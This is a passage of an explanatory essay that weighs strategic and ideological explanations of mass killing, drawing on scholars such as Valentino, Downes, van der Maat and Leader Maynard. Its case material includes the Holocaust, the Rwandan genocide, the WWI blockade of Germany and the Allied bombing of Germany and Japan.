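# Can security motives alone lead to mass killing, without hatred or dehumanizing ideology?

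## What counts as mass killing, and what the two explanations claim

Mass killing is the intentional killing of very large numbers of civilians in an organized campaign. In *Ideology and Mass Killing*, Leader Maynard (2022) puts the death toll since 1900 at between 80 and 200 million, compared with about 34 million soldiers killed in battle in the twentieth century. States have done most of this killing, and scholars disagree about why. The strategic explanation is that leaders who feel threatened choose mass killing as a means to ordinary ends, such as winning a war or keeping power. The ideological explanation is that a threat leads to extermination only where a belief system already defines some group as alien, dangerous or less than human.

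During the Second World War, American aircraft bombed Japan for nine months in 1944 and 1945. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey (1946), the American government's study of the air war, estimated that the attacks, including the atomic bombs, caused about 806,000 civilian casualties, of whom about 330,000 died. The bombing stopped when Japan surrendered in August 1945.

A year earlier, between 15 May and 9 July 1944, Hungarian gendarmes working under SS guidance deported around 440,000 Jews from Hungary. Most went to Auschwitz-Birkenau, where SS men killed the majority in gas chambers, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Deportation of Hungarian Jews*. The deportees had no army, and no government that could give in on their behalf. According to the museum, Hungary's regent, Miklós Horthy, ordered a halt in July because the war was going badly and Allied leaders were threatening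 war crimes trials, rather than because of anything the victims had done.

The killers in both the bombing and the deportations had a security motive of some kind. The deportations, unlike the bombing, look like an end in themselves rather than a means to one. But Nazi leaders believed in a Jewish world conspiracy, and Leader Maynard points out that they too killed to protect the state and the community, though from enemies they had imagined. The dispute is over whether a security motive can lead to mass killing without an ideological belief behind it.

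### Numbers and groups

There is no principled minimum number of deaths for a mass killing. Valentino (2013), in *Final Solutions*, the best-known statement of the strategic account, requires at least 50,000 intentional deaths of noncombatants within five years. Other researchers use 5,000 deaths in a campaign, or 1,000 in a year. Leader Maynard instead defines mass killing by its form, as a large-scale, coordinated campaign of lethal violence that systematically targets civilians. When he needs a number, he assumes 10,000 deaths a year, but he calls any such threshold rather arbitrary and says it should scale with population size. The bombing of Japan and the Hungarian deportations exceed all of these thresholds.

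The legal definition of genocide depends on intent. The United Nations Genocide Convention of 1948 covers acts intended to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part, including killing, preventing births and forcibly transferring children. It does not cover political groups. The United Nations' *Genocide Convention FactSheet* (2023) describes the wording as a compromise among member states. The political scientist Harff (2003) writes in *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust* that the first draft included political groups, but the Soviet Union and its allies rejected it.

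Harff therefore uses a wider category, geno-/politicide, meaning a sustained policy by a government, or by a contender for power in a civil war, that aims to destroy a communal or political group in whole or part. Perpetrators of genocide define their victims mainly by communal identity, while perpetrators of politicide define them mainly by political opposition. She classes Iraq's Anfal campaign against the Kurds as a politicide because it struck the mostly rural supporters of two Kurdish parties while many other Kurds served in the Iraqi army and bureaucracy. Her definition sets no minimum death toll, so she counts the killing of about 900 Baha'is in Iran under Khomeini as genocide, though it falls below every threshold for mass killing given above.

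The words "in part" make this a broad category. For Harff, perpetrators need only aim to kill enough people that the group stops functioning as a social or political body, so her list includes Chile after 1973, with an estimated 5,000 to 10,000 victims, alongside Rwanda and Cambodia. Perpetrators seldom announce their intent, so she infers it from signs: agents of the state do the killing, repression far exceeds anything the opposition has done, the authorities ignore isolated murders, and elites spread hate propaganda. The last sign makes it harder to use her list to test whether ideology causes genocide, because campaigns accompanied by hateful rhetoric are somewhat more likely to be included.

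### Killing to control and killing to destroy

A distinction from the study of civil wars captures the difference between Tokyo and Auschwitz better than a death toll or the legal definition does. Kalyvas (2006), in *Concepts*, separates violence that aims to control a population from violence that aims to exterminate it. Violence is of the first kind if at least one of the parties intends to govern the people it attacks, and the practical sign is that those people can surrender. In many civil wars, governments offer amnesties to insurgents and spare civilians who change sides, whereas in a genocide surrender only speeds up the killing.

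Coercive killing is the killing of civilians to make the survivors or their government give in, and it can stop when they do. Extermination is the attempt to kill every member of a group within reach, whether or not they surrender. The sociologist Helen Fein, whom Harff quotes, likewise requires in her definition of genocide that the destruction be "sustained regardless of the surrender or lack of threat offered by the victim".

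Coercion also separates the victim of the violence from its target. Kalyvas gives the example of someone who tortures a child to make her father reveal where a third person is hiding. The child is the victim, but the father is the target because only he can comply. So far as the bombing was coercive, the residents of Tokyo were in the child's position and their government was in the father's. Coercion therefore requires someone to be left alive to obey. In *Making and Unmaking Nations*, the political scientist Straus (2016) draws the same distinction, arguing that coercive violence signals the consequences of defiance, whereas genocide "is not communicative violence".

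For this reason, evidence about one kind of killing does not necessarily apply to the other. A commander who burns cities until the enemy surrenders has shown that he will kill huge numbers of civilians for a military purpose, but not that he would keep killing them after the surrender. The usual strategic reason for killing civilians is to change what the survivors do, and that reason no longer applies when the aim is to exterminate the whole group.

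A security motive for extermination has to be of a different kind, and Straus describes one. Leaders come to see a group as a threat that they cannot win over by coercion, change or confine to one area. Someone who believed this about every member of a group could reason his way to killing them all without feeling anything about them. The central question in the debate is probably whether anyone comes to believe it about infants and the elderly without an ideology that leads them to.

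Campaigns mix the two purposes, so it is safer to classify purposes than whole wars. Kalyvas gives the example of the German occupiers of Poland, who set out to exterminate the Polish elites while exploiting and controlling everyone else. He also notes that a counterinsurgency campaign can begin as an effort to regain control of an area and degenerate into genocidal violence.

The historian Moses, in *Genocide as a Category Mistake*, objects to setting genocide apart at all. He argues that people who reserve their horror for genocide are less shocked by civilian deaths from bombing, blockades and sanctions. Leader Maynard similarly warns that scholars who study genocide in isolation exaggerate its peculiarities and miss its links to other violence. Both warnings are fair. The distinction between coercion and extermination concerns causes and does not imply that either set of deaths is less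 grave.

### Three claims, and who holds them

Someone who says that security motives are enough for mass killing might mean any of three things:

1. Leaders can kill very large numbers of civilians without hatred or an exclusionary ideology.
2. Leaders can set out to exterminate a group without hatred or an exclusionary ideology.
3. Threat alone is sufficient for coercive killing or for extermination, whatever leaders believe about the victims.

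Harff defines an exclusionary ideology as a belief system whose overriding purpose or principle justifies restricting, persecuting or eliminating certain categories of people. People can hold such an ideology without strong feeling, so the absence of hatred in a case does not show that ideology was absent too.

The claims require different evidence. One clear case of mass killing without hatred or ideology would establish that neither is necessary for killing civilians en masse. Showing that neither is necessary for extermination would take a clear case of extermination without them. Showing that security motives are sufficient is much harder, because that claim also covers every crisis in which frightened leaders held back from mass killing.

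Leader Maynard calls one camp of scholars "traditional-ideological." They trace mass killing to extremist goals and hatreds, an argument that goes back to Hannah Arendt, Karl Popper and Isaiah Berlin on totalitarianism. Daniel Goldhagen makes the strongest version of this argument. According to Leader Maynard, Goldhagen treats mass support for "eliminationist anti-Semitism" among ordinary Germans as the necessary and sufficient motive for the Holocaust.

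Rationalists hold that mass killing is a brutal but sometimes useful way to reach goals that all regimes share. Most, including Alexander Downes, think it does not depend on any particular worldview. Situationists explain it by the pressures on the people who carry it out, such as orders, bureaucratic routine and the wish to conform with comrades.

Rationalists and situationists who doubt ideology's role argue that few perpetrators have deep ideological commitments, and that radical ideologies are largely a symptom of war, upheaval and authoritarian rule. Leader Maynard takes a middle position. He sees mass killing as ordinary security politics radicalized by an extreme ideology.

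The camps do not correspond exactly to the three claims. Valentino argues that ethnic hatred and discrimination play a much smaller part than people commonly assume, but he does not say that they play none. He also describes mass killing as a policy that serves leaders' "most important ideological or political objectives", in a passage that Leader Maynard quotes with approval. Citing Valentino for the view that threat alone is sufficient therefore overstates his position.

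### A two-by-two test

A cause is necessary if the outcome never occurs without it, and sufficient if the outcome always follows from it. Comparing the four combinations of threat and ideology, each present or absent, shows where the two explanations differ.

| | No exclusionary ideology | Exclusionary ideology |
|---|---|---|
| **Serious threat** | Strategic account: mass killing, about as often as in the cell to the right. Ideological account: coercive killing perhaps, extermination never. | Both accounts: mass killing, including extermination. |
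| **No serious threat** | Both accounts: no mass killing. | Strategic account: no mass killing. Ideological account: none if ideology needs a crisis to work on; extermination if hatred is sufficient by itself. |

Most of the famous genocides belong in the top right cell, where both accounts fit, so they don't favor either one. Straus complains that researchers who compare genocides only with one another end up with theories that predict far more genocide than there has been. Cases in the top left cell can decide the matter. A clear extermination there would show that ideology is unnecessary. Restraint there, under threats as severe as those in the top right, would count against the claim that threat is sufficient. Straus looked for such cases in Africa and compared Côte d'Ivoire, Mali and Senegal, where genocide could have happened but did not, with Rwanda and Sudan.

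If "threat" just means war, threats are not sufficient for mass killing, because states have targeted civilians in only a fifth to a third of all wars, according to research that Leader Maynard cites. A defender of the sufficiency claim can narrow it to threats of a certain severity, facing leaders who have the means to kill and no easier way to end the threat. That is reasonable if the defender describes the threat before checking whether the killing happened.

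The harder problem is that threat and ideology are not independent. Ottoman leaders in 1915 feared that Armenian nationalists would side with Russia, which is a possible strategic explanation for the genocide that followed. But the vast majority of Armenians did not side with Russia, as Leader Maynard stresses, and other European empires with similar fears about their minorities did not annihilate them. He concludes that Ottoman leaders saw the threat as they did only because of an ideology they already held. A strategic theorist could reply that no two empires faced quite the same danger. To settle this, a researcher would have to measure the leaders' ideology before the crisis, and separately from what they said about the danger.

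How broadly "ideology" is defined also matters. Leader Maynard uses it for any distinctive political worldview, and every government has one, so the left-hand column is empty by definition. He ties the danger to a hardline subset of worldviews, so his claim is not purely a matter of definition. Even so, he could be right that every mass killing has an ideological side while some mass killings involve no exclusionary ideology in Harff's sense.

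Leader Maynard's causal claim is also weaker than Goldhagen's. He argues that several different sets of causes can lead to mass killing, and that each must include the ideological justification of violence, which is not enough on its own. In his account, this justification is like oxygen in a fire, which is always necessary but also needs something to start the fire, such as a match or a lightning strike.

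### Leaders, organizations and killers

Ideology might matter to the leaders who decide on mass killing, the organizations that carry it out, or the individuals who kill, and its influence can be strong at one level and weak at another. The camps disagree partly because they focus on different levels. Leader Maynard observes that rationalists mostly ask why leaders start a campaign, while situationists mostly ask why followers take part, so both can be right.

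Kalyvas suggests that leaders can act from strategy while their followers act from passion. The Nazi policy of reprisals in occupied Europe came from the centre, but openly sadistic junior officers often carried it out. The reverse also happens. Leader Maynard reports that secret police and armies sometimes go to great lengths to keep sadists and uncontrollably hateful people out of their ranks. A campaign that began in a leader's hatred may then be carried out by people who feel little.

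Once an ideology has become part of an institution's rules and habits, he argues, members who do not believe in it still face pressure to act as if they did. An interviewer who found no believers among the killers would therefore learn about the killers' motives but little about why the institution had them kill those particular victims.

The same caution applies to Valentino's finding that a small group of leaders usually starts a mass killing, often without active support from the wider society. This is good evidence that mass killing doesn't require widespread hatred. But the fewer people it takes to make the decision, the less everyone else's attitudes reveal about what those few believed.

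## How leaders come to see mass killing as a useful strategy

Valentino's theory focuses on the few people at the top. He argues that they turn to mass killing when they believe that a group threatens their power or their plans for society, and that milder ways of dealing with it have failed. They need men to do the killing, but not an enthusiastic public.

Valentino divides mass killings into coercive ones and dispossessive ones, in which a regime sets out to strip a group of its land, homes or way of life, and kills in the process. *Mass Killing as a Last Resort* (Su, 2010), a student's summary of Valentino's book, sorts the eight cases he studies into his narrower categories. The communist killings in the Soviet Union, China and Cambodia were dispossessive, as were the ethnic killings of Armenians, Jews and Tutsi. The campaigns against guerrillas in Guatemala and Soviet-occupied Afghanistan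 were coercive.

Valentino's main evidence that mass killing is a means rather than an end is that leaders tried other policies first. The Bolsheviks imposed controls on farming in 1918, met a peasant revolt, and retreated to more permissive policies in 1921. Stalin forced peasants into collective farms only after a grain crisis and rumors that Poland and Germany were plotting to redraw the map of Eastern Europe at Soviet expense. Valentino estimates that between 8.5 and 14.5 million people died. The Nazi leadership pushed Jews to emigrate and planned to deport them before it ordered their extermination in the late summer of 1941. Valentino finds no document from before 1941 that shows a plan for systematic murder. In Rwanda, Hutu politicians drove thousands of Tutsi out of the country around the end of colonial rule. Three decades later, Tutsi exiles in Uganda formed the Rwandan Patriotic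 Front (RPF) and invaded. According to Su, Hutu leaders in 1994 saw letting the Tutsi leave as a mistake they did not want to repeat.

This sequence is suggestive, but it fits more than one explanation. A leader who wanted a group dead from the start might also begin with deportation if he did not yet have the means to kill everyone or the cover of a war.

### Killing villagers to defeat guerrillas

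The strategic account is strongest for guerrilla wars. Guerrillas hide well and are hard to beat in battle, but they depend on local people for food and supplies. In a passage reprinted in Political Violence at a Glance's *Political Violence Thought of the Week* (2012), Valentino describes this civilian network as "virtually defenseless and impossible to conceal". Some regimes therefore find it easier to attack the villagers than the fighters. Mao compared guerrillas to fish swimming in the sea of the people, and Valentino describes the strategy as draining the sea to catch the fish.

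Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay (2004), in *Draining the Sea*, tested the idea on 147 wars between 1945 and 2000. Mass killing was significantly more likely in guerrilla wars than in other wars. Among guerrilla wars, it was much more likely when the guerrillas had strong active support from the local population or posed a major military threat to the regime. We would expect both results if leaders were calculating, because attacking villagers hurts guerrillas more when they rely on those villagers, and a regime will risk more to stop a stronger enemy. It is hard to explain through hatred alone why mass killing depends so much on how the enemy fights.

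The causation could partly run the other way, though, because massacres push people toward the rebels. *Genocidal Consolidation* (Van der Maat 2020) gives the example of Darfur, where indiscriminate raids spurred an insurgency. In *The Urban Bias in Research on Civil Wars*, Kalyvas (2004) worries that the sources may be skewed, because most accounts of civil wars come from writers based in cities, while most of the fighting happens in the countryside. He directs this criticism at research on civil wars generally, including Valentino's case studies of guerrilla war, which rely on other people's histories. In his fieldwork in Greece, he found massacres that no history had recorded. If that is typical, researchers may be misjudging both how much support guerrillas had and how many civilians died.

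It is also unclear how often the strategy works. The usual view is that indiscriminate killing backfires, although Downes, in *Draining the Sea by Filling the Graves*, notes that some governments have defeated insurgencies with it. Valentino's theory requires only that leaders expect it to work.

### The choice as an inequality

A simple comparison of expected costs shows what a leader has to believe before killing looks worthwhile. Let q be the chance, in the leader's estimate, that the group will attack if he does nothing, and let L be the loss he would suffer if it did. Each policy removes some share r of that risk and has a cost c of its own. The expected cost of a policy is then the loss it fails to prevent plus the price of carrying it out:

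q × L × (1 − r) + c

Write k for killing and a for the best alternative, which might be a negotiated settlement, resettlement or ordinary policing. Killing has the lower expected cost when

q × L × (r_k − r_a) > c_k − c_a

The left side is the extra protection that the leader expects from killing, and the right side is the extra price.

As an invented example, suppose that an attack would cause the leader a loss of 100 units. Killing would remove 95% of the risk but cause a loss of 20, and the best alternative would remove 70% and cause a loss of 5. If q is the leader's estimate of the chance of attack, killing reduces the expected loss from an attack by 25q more than the alternative does, but adds 15 more in other losses. It is therefore the better option for the leader only if q exceeds 0.6. A leader who puts the chance of attack at 80% expects a total loss of 24 from killing and 29 from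 the alternative. One who puts it at 40% expects 22 from killing and 17 from the alternative.

The leader's choice depends on how much better killing works than the alternative. If the alternative removed 85% of the risk instead of 70%, q would have to exceed 1.5, which is impossible, so even a very frightened leader would not choose killing. If the alternative removed only 45%, a leader would choose killing at any q above 0.3. This puts Valentino's "last resort" argument in numbers. Each time a milder policy fails, r_a falls, and a leader needs less fear to choose killing. The model also fits the results on guerrilla wars. Popular support for the guerrillas raises r_k, because losing the villagers would hurt them more, and a militarily strong insurgency raises q or L.

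The inequality has no term for hatred. The victims' deaths count against killing only to the extent that the leader includes them in c_k, either because he minds killing people or because he fears resistance and foreign intervention.

A leader rarely knows q with confidence. Uzonyi (2026), in *State-Committed Mass Atrocities in Civil Wars*, treats uncertainty as a key factor in the escalation to atrocities. In the simple version above, uncertainty about q makes no difference by itself, because only the leader's average estimate counts. But it matters a great deal to a leader who plans for the worst case, because he acts on the highest q he finds plausible.

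### Killing an outgroup to defeat rivals at home

So far, the threat has come from the victims or the guerrillas they feed. Van der Maat argues that in many mass killings the leader really fears rivals inside his own regime. Roughly 40% of the episodes he counts since the Second World War took place in areas the government securely controlled, where it could have picked out its opponents individually. Leaders in these episodes often purged their senior colleagues at about the same time. This combination is puzzling because indiscriminate killing provokes resistance and a purge can provoke a coup, and a cautious leader would not take both risks at once.

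He explains this through what he calls genocidal consolidation. A dictator who moves directly against a powerful rival gives the rival's supporters a reason to unite. If the dictator instead sends militias against an outgroup, every local official has to help, stand aside or resist. Officials who resist reveal their loyalties, and the dictator's men kill or replace them. Most of the others avoid drawing attention or change sides. The militiamen get loot and status, and the dictator gets an armed force that his rival does not control. Once the rival has lost his supporters, the dictator can purge him.

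Van der Maat's main example is Rwanda. After President Habyarimana was assassinated in 1994, the army, under reformist Hutu officers, exchanged fire for three days with the Presidential Guard, which hard-liners controlled. Resistance to the genocide was strongest in regions where reformists dominated. As hard-liners took over neighboring communes, their militias moved into those still resisting, and local officials increasingly gave in or stepped down. Within two weeks the hard-liners controlled all of the Hutu-run state.

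In van der Maat's account, killing an entire group can serve a coercive purpose because the people who have to obey are members of the leader's own group. This answers the objection that coercion needs someone left alive to obey. Hutu officials were the target of the coercion, so killing the Tutsi could serve that purpose even though nothing the Tutsi did would have saved them.

Van der Maat tested the theory on nondemocratic countries from 1950 to 2004, with one observation per country per year (2,564 in all). He treated coups, failed coup attempts and rumored plots as signs of rivalry within the regime. Mass violence outside guerrilla war began 12 times, six of them after such rivalry. The rate was about 2% a year with rivalry and 0.3% without it. He found no significant relationship between rivalry and killing in guerrilla wars after controlling for other factors.

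Leaders purged powerful rivals in half of the years in which this kind of killing was under way, compared with 13% of other years. The leaders who carried out such killings purged rivals in only 3.5% of their other years in power, so they were probably not just unusually violent men.

Twelve onsets is a small sample, however, and van der Maat counted every episode outside guerrilla war as a case of genocidal consolidation. He acknowledges that this coding does not favor his explanation over others. Rivalry is also far from sufficient, since 98% of the observations with a coup or a rumored plot were not followed by mass violence of this kind.

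The timing of the killing in Rwanda is also hard to explain by consolidation of power alone. According to Su, Valentino puts the death toll at 500,000 to 800,000, of whom perhaps 250,000 died in the first two weeks. If the hard-liners had secured the Hutu state by then, half or more of the victims died after the killing had served its purpose against their rivals. Consolidation may well explain why the genocide began and how it spread so fast, but the war against the RPF, ideology, or both must explain why the militias kept hunting Tutsi for another three months.

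Van der Maat thinks that ideology poorly explains when mass killing happens. A leader with a murderous vision of society should wait until he is secure, but these leaders acted when they were least secure. He also thinks a single ideology is compatible with many policies. Pol Pot starved Cambodia's Northwest region, which a rival faction controlled, though his communism would have allowed him to target a different region. But van der Maat accepts that ideology shapes how leaders see threats, and that it gives militias a moral excuse and a clear set of targets. In his theory, the leader need not hate the outgroup himself, as long as militiamen are willing to kill its members and few officials will risk their lives to protect them.

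### Battlefield losses and coups

General risk factors such as civil war or dictatorship can last for decades, so they cannot explain why a mass killing starts in one year rather than another. In *Triggers of State-Led Mass Killing*, Chesler and Verdeja (2025) looked for events that come just before mass killings. They used data on all countries from 1989 to 2017 and event coincidence analysis, which tests whether one kind of event follows another more often than expected by chance.

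Researchers tested seven possible triggers of mass killing: government losses in battle, rebel killings of civilians, fighting that spilled over from elsewhere, violent protests, nonviolent protests, attempted coups and successful coups. Significant battlefield losses and successful coups were the strongest and most consistent triggers, especially in unstable autocracies with a weak rule of law. Violent protests had a weak effect in autocracies. Rebel killings of civilians, spillover and nonviolent protests did not systematically set off mass killing.

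The null result for rebel killings of civilians is probably the most informative, because rebel massacres should be among the best predictors of mass killing if public rage or a wish for revenge drove governments to it. Governments seem to respond instead to dangers to themselves. A lost battle raises q in the inequality, and it also lowers r_a because it shows that ordinary fighting is not working.

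Successful coups are harder to interpret. New rulers are insecure and may kill to protect themselves, as van der Maat would expect. But a coup also replaces the people whose beliefs determine q and everything else in the calculation, so the killing might instead result from the new rulers' different ideology. Evidence about timing also does not show that ideology is unnecessary, because a belief held for twenty years will not appear as a trigger even if no killing could have happened without it.

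### Rational means, irrational ends

The genocide scholar Gregory Stanton, reviewing Valentino's book in the *Wilson Quarterly*, borrowed Max Weber's point that people can use rational means to pursue the most irrational ends. The Nazis planned the death camps meticulously, but their goal of a Europe without Jews was irrational because Jews threatened Germany's survival only in Hitler's fantasies. In Stanton's view, Valentino explains how leaders moved from ethnic cleansing to killing but never adequately explains why they wanted ethnic cleansing.

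Stanton also disputes that killing was a last resort. He says the Ottoman authorities deported Armenians into the Syrian desert as a way of killing them, and that Hutu extremists in 1994 let no Tutsi escape. The Armenian example is a serious problem for Valentino, because a deportation designed to kill is not a milder policy that failed. The Rwandan example is weaker, because a strategic theory would predict that Hutu leaders would close off escape if they believed the earlier expulsions had produced an invading army.

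Third, he objects that five of the eight cases are political rather than ethnic killings, which favors a political explanation from the start. The objection is only partly fair, because Valentino also tests his theory against some counterinsurgency campaigns that did not end in mass killing.

Valentino accepts much of the main objection, since he counts leaders' ideological objectives among the ends that mass killing serves. In his chapter on the Holocaust, he writes that Hitler and a small circle of radical antisemites sincerely believed Jews were a mortal political and racial danger. Van der Maat makes the opposite criticism to Stanton's, that Valentino relies on ideology to explain every mass killing outside guerrilla war. Both criticisms have some merit, because Valentino takes leaders' goals and fears as given and asks how they acted on them. His theory is therefore purely strategic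 only where almost any government would have the same goals and fears.

Each term of the inequality mixes things that an outsider could check with things that depend on the leader's own beliefs and values.

| Term | What evidence could settle | What the leader's beliefs or values add |
|---|---|---|
| q, the chance of attack | Whether the group has weapons, an organization and a record of attacks | What its members secretly intend, and whether they all think alike |
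| L, the loss | How much territory or how many lives an attack could cost | How much he values his office, his revolution or the purity of the nation |
| r_k, the risk that killing removes | How similar campaigns turned out | Whether the danger lies in what people do or in who they are |
| r_a, the risk that the alternative removes | Whether earlier agreements or resettlements held | Whether members of the group could ever keep a promise |
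| c_k and c_a, the costs | Troops, money, resistance and foreign reactions | Whether the victims' deaths count as a cost, and whether sharing power does |

In a guerrilla war, evidence can settle much of the middle column, and leaders with very different worldviews might reach similar estimates. Hutu leaders in 1994 faced a real army, but they also had to assume that Tutsi farmers and their children were part of it. For the Nazis, the evidence pointed to a q close to zero, and their higher estimate came from belief. The inequality can therefore be made to fit any mass killing after the fact by assuming that the leader's q was high enough. It explains a killing only when there is evidence for its terms apart from the killing itself.

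It also shows why extermination is harder to justify on strategic grounds than mass killing in general. The best alternative to killing everyone may be to kill fewer people. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that killing only the men of fighting age would remove 90% of the risk at a cost of 12, and that killing everyone else would remove another 5% at a further cost of 8. With L at 100, that last step is worth at most 5 units even if the leader is certain of an attack, so a purely calculating leader would not take it. He would take it only if he thought that the women, children and old people posed much more of the danger, or that killing them would cost him almost nothing.

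## Democracies that starved and bombed enemy civilians

In the two world wars, the British and American governments killed hundreds of thousands of civilians by blockade and bombing. Many of the dead were infants and old people who posed no danger, but the two governments aimed to make enemy governments give in or to wreck the economies that supplied enemy armies.

### Desperation and the wish for land

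Downes (2006), in *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, argues that states attack enemy civilians for one of two reasons. The first is desperation to win a long war of attrition and save their own soldiers. Attacking civilians lets a government keep fighting with fewer losses and might force the enemy to quit. The second is a plan to annex land where enemy civilians live. The government attacks them to get rid of people who could hinder its army now or rebel later. Downes tested this argument with a multivariate analysis of interstate wars between 1816 and 2003. Holding other factors constant, states were more likely to attack civilians in wars of attrition and when they planned to annex land.

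In *Targeting Civilians in War*, Downes tries to explain civilian victimization, which is broader than mass killing. He defines it as a government strategy that either targets noncombatants on purpose or uses force so indiscriminately that it predictably kills large numbers of them. An outburst by frustrated troops counts only if political leaders learn of the practice and let it continue. He treats munitions workers as combatants but still counts most people as civilians, citing an estimate that 75% of an industrial country's population does no war-related work.

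Democracy does little to protect enemy civilians. *Restraint or Propellant* (Downes, 2007) examined how many civilians states killed in interstate wars between 1900 and 2003. Democracies were significantly more likely than other states to kill more than 50,000 noncombatants. In wars of attrition, they killed about as many as autocracies did, and perhaps more. One possible reason is that elected leaders answer to voters whose sons are dying at the front. But Downes found no support for the related idea that accountable leaders choose easy wars, which end quickly and kill few civilians.

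Britain and the United States had the navies and bomber fleets to kill on this scale, which probably explains part of the result. The data also leave out governments that kill their own citizens, as Stalin and Mao did. The finding counts against the view that mass killing requires a totalitarian creed, but it does not show that democracies are more murderous in general.

A rival explanation is that states kill the civilians of enemies they regard as barbarians and spare those of enemies they regard as civilized. The test is whether the enemy's identity still matters after accounting for attrition and annexation. Downes thinks it does not, according to *Victims of War*, a critical review in The Wilson Quarterly that calls him a reductionist for seeking a single set of explanations for a complex phenomenon.

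Wars between states, however, are poorly suited to testing the effects of contempt, because Europeans fought many of the people they called savages in colonial wars, which Downes's interstate sample mostly leaves out. MacDonald, in *Civilized Barbarism*, collected 193 colonial wars from 1816 to 2003 and argues that ignoring them has distorted what scholars believe about violence against civilians. Downes's result is therefore good evidence that states can target civilians without regarding them as barbarians, but weak evidence that contempt never matters.

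The timing of attacks on civilians is another test of motive. Contempt can exist from the first day of a war, but desperation takes time to build, so a government that attacks civilians only after its other plans have failed looks more desperate than contemptuous.

### The blockade of Germany

Britain began its naval blockade of Germany in August 1914. Most governments understood the law to let merchants ship food to a neutral port, even if it later reached an enemy country, as long as it was not for military use. The House of Lords had refused to approve the Declaration of London, a 1909 agreement on naval warfare, but the Mises Institute, a libertarian organization hostile to the blockade, points out that the British Admiralty had included the declaration in its manuals.

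On 1 March 1915, Britain and France announced that they would stop food shipments to Germany as well. They presented the decision as a response to the submarine campaign Germany had announced on 4 February. Downes, quoted in the opinion magazine CounterPunch (2015), calls the German announcement "an excellent pretext to interdict German food imports" without offending neutral countries.

The decision came seven months into the war. The Western Front had been deadlocked since late 1914, which fits a theory about attrition, but Britain was not close to defeat. The theory covers this case only if "desperation" includes expecting a long and costly war. That definition makes the theory harder to test, because almost any government in a stalled war would count as desperate.

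Between 478,500 and 800,000 German civilians died from diseases related to hunger and malnutrition, according to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Blockade of Germany*. It is still unclear how many of those deaths the blockade caused. The German government also took men and horses from farms for its army, and its explosives factories used nitrogen that farmers needed for fertilizer.

British leaders' intentions are also hard to establish. Downes notes that their memoirs never mention aiming to starve the German people, and he recommends looking at internal documents and at what governments did. His definition avoids some of the difficulty by including strategies that predictably kill civilians, whether or not anyone wanted them dead.

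During the South African War of 1899–1902, the British army confined Boer women and children in camps, where about 28,000 people died, mostly of disease. Valentino classes the deaths as intentional because the policy was aimed directly at civilians and their deaths were foreseeable. Downes disagrees, quoting the historian Thomas Pakenham's judgment that the British commander, Lord Kitchener, did not desire the deaths and "was simply not interested". If Pakenham is right, the camps do not meet a strict definition of mass killing, but they show that a commander with a military purpose can cause thousands of deaths through indifference.

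The Allies continued the blockade after the fighting in Europe ended on 11 November 1918. They let food shipments through from March 1919 and lifted the blockade in July, after Germany had signed and ratified the peace treaty. The blockade was still coercive, since the Allies wanted the German government to meet their terms, but hungry civilians had to wait months for it to do so. The historian Osborne considers the blockade essential to Britain's survival, and the Dublin Review of Books calls him "a kind of apologist", particularly for the months after the armistice. His defense is hard to accept for those months, when the Allies had interned most of the German fleet.

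### Bombing German cities

After the fall of France in 1940, Britain had no army that could return to the continent. Churchill wrote that July that only a devastating attack by heavy bombers could bring Hitler down. British crews mostly aimed at factories, oil plants and railways, and flew at night because they lost too many aircraft by day. In August 1941, the Butt Report, an official study of the crews' photographs, found that only about one in three crews who claimed to have attacked their target had come within five miles of it.

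Bomber Command could hit a city but could not reliably hit a factory within it. In February 1942 the Air Ministry told it to focus on "the morale of the enemy civil population and in particular, of the industrial workers". Downes quotes this order as proof that the deaths were the aim of the strategy rather than a side effect. He puts the deaths from the British campaign at 300,000. Most estimates for all Allied bombing of Germany are between 350,000 and 600,000.

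The American air force officially aimed at precise targets, but Downes counts seventy raids that the air force itself described as attacks on a "city area". It also devoted about half of its effort to bombing by radar, which its officers knew was equivalent to British area bombing. A large share of the bombs carried on these raids were incendiaries, which burn houses well but do little damage to rail yards, the official targets.

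The 1942 order to bomb cities fits Downes's theory closely, because British leaders gave it after other ways of fighting had failed. Desperation explains the later bombing less well. Bomber Command dropped most of its bombs after the start of 1944, when the Allies were winning, and the raid on Dresden, which killed about 25,000 people, came in February 1945. Downes can reply that governments also kill civilians to save their own soldiers, and Allied soldiers were still dying.

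The culture and interests of Britain's bomber force probably help explain why a campaign that began out of weakness grew as the country became stronger, although Downes is skeptical of theories that blame military organizations. By 1944 the force was huge, and its commander, Arthur Harris, believed in destroying cities and resisted pressure to concentrate on oil plants. In March 1945 Churchill questioned whether to continue bombing cities for the sake of terror. The Air Staff ended area bombing in April, a few weeks before Germany surrendered.

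### Racial hatred and the firebombing of Japan

American B-29 bombers began regular raids on Japan from the Mariana Islands in November 1944. For three months they mostly targeted aircraft factories from high altitude, but cloud and strong winds spoiled their aim. Curtis LeMay took command in January 1945, and in March he ordered low-altitude night raids with incendiaries. On the night of 9–10 March the bombers burned much of eastern Tokyo and killed between 80,000 and 100,000 people. They later burned dozens of other cities. American officers argued that small workshops in residential districts supplied Japan's arms factories, and that bombing might make an invasion unnecessary.

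The firebombing of Japan is not a clear case of killing without hatred. John Dower's *War Without Mercy*, the best-known study of racial hatred in the Pacific war, documents how Americans portrayed the Japanese as apes, insects and vermin, while often distinguishing Nazis from "good Germans". Japanese propagandists portrayed Americans as demons. Late in the war, a minority of Americans told pollsters that they wanted to kill all Japanese people. The US government also interned about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry, most of them American citizens, and did nothing on that scale to German Americans.

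The bombing of Germany is a better case because the British did not generally regard Germans as a lower race, though many hated them by 1942. British airmen still killed about as many German civilians as American airmen killed in Japan, so racial hatred cannot have been necessary for bombing on this scale.

Hatred or dehumanizing ideology might still have made the bombing of Japan worse. The American air force bombed both countries, but it kept claiming that its bombing of Germany was precise and largely abandoned that claim over Japan. Japanese civilians also died faster, within nine months, whereas British area bombing of Germany lasted more than three years.

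The difference has other explanations, though. Japan's wooden cities burned more easily, its air defenses were weaker, and the Japanese total includes the victims of two atomic bombs. The Americans had also learned from the bombing of Germany by the time they reached Japan. In 1943 the US Army built replicas of both German and Japanese houses in the Utah desert and tested incendiaries on them, so it was preparing to burn the homes of both peoples. Hatred may well have made officers less hesitant and the public less critical, but its effect is hard to separate from those of geography and technology.

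### Whether bombing doctrine was an ideology

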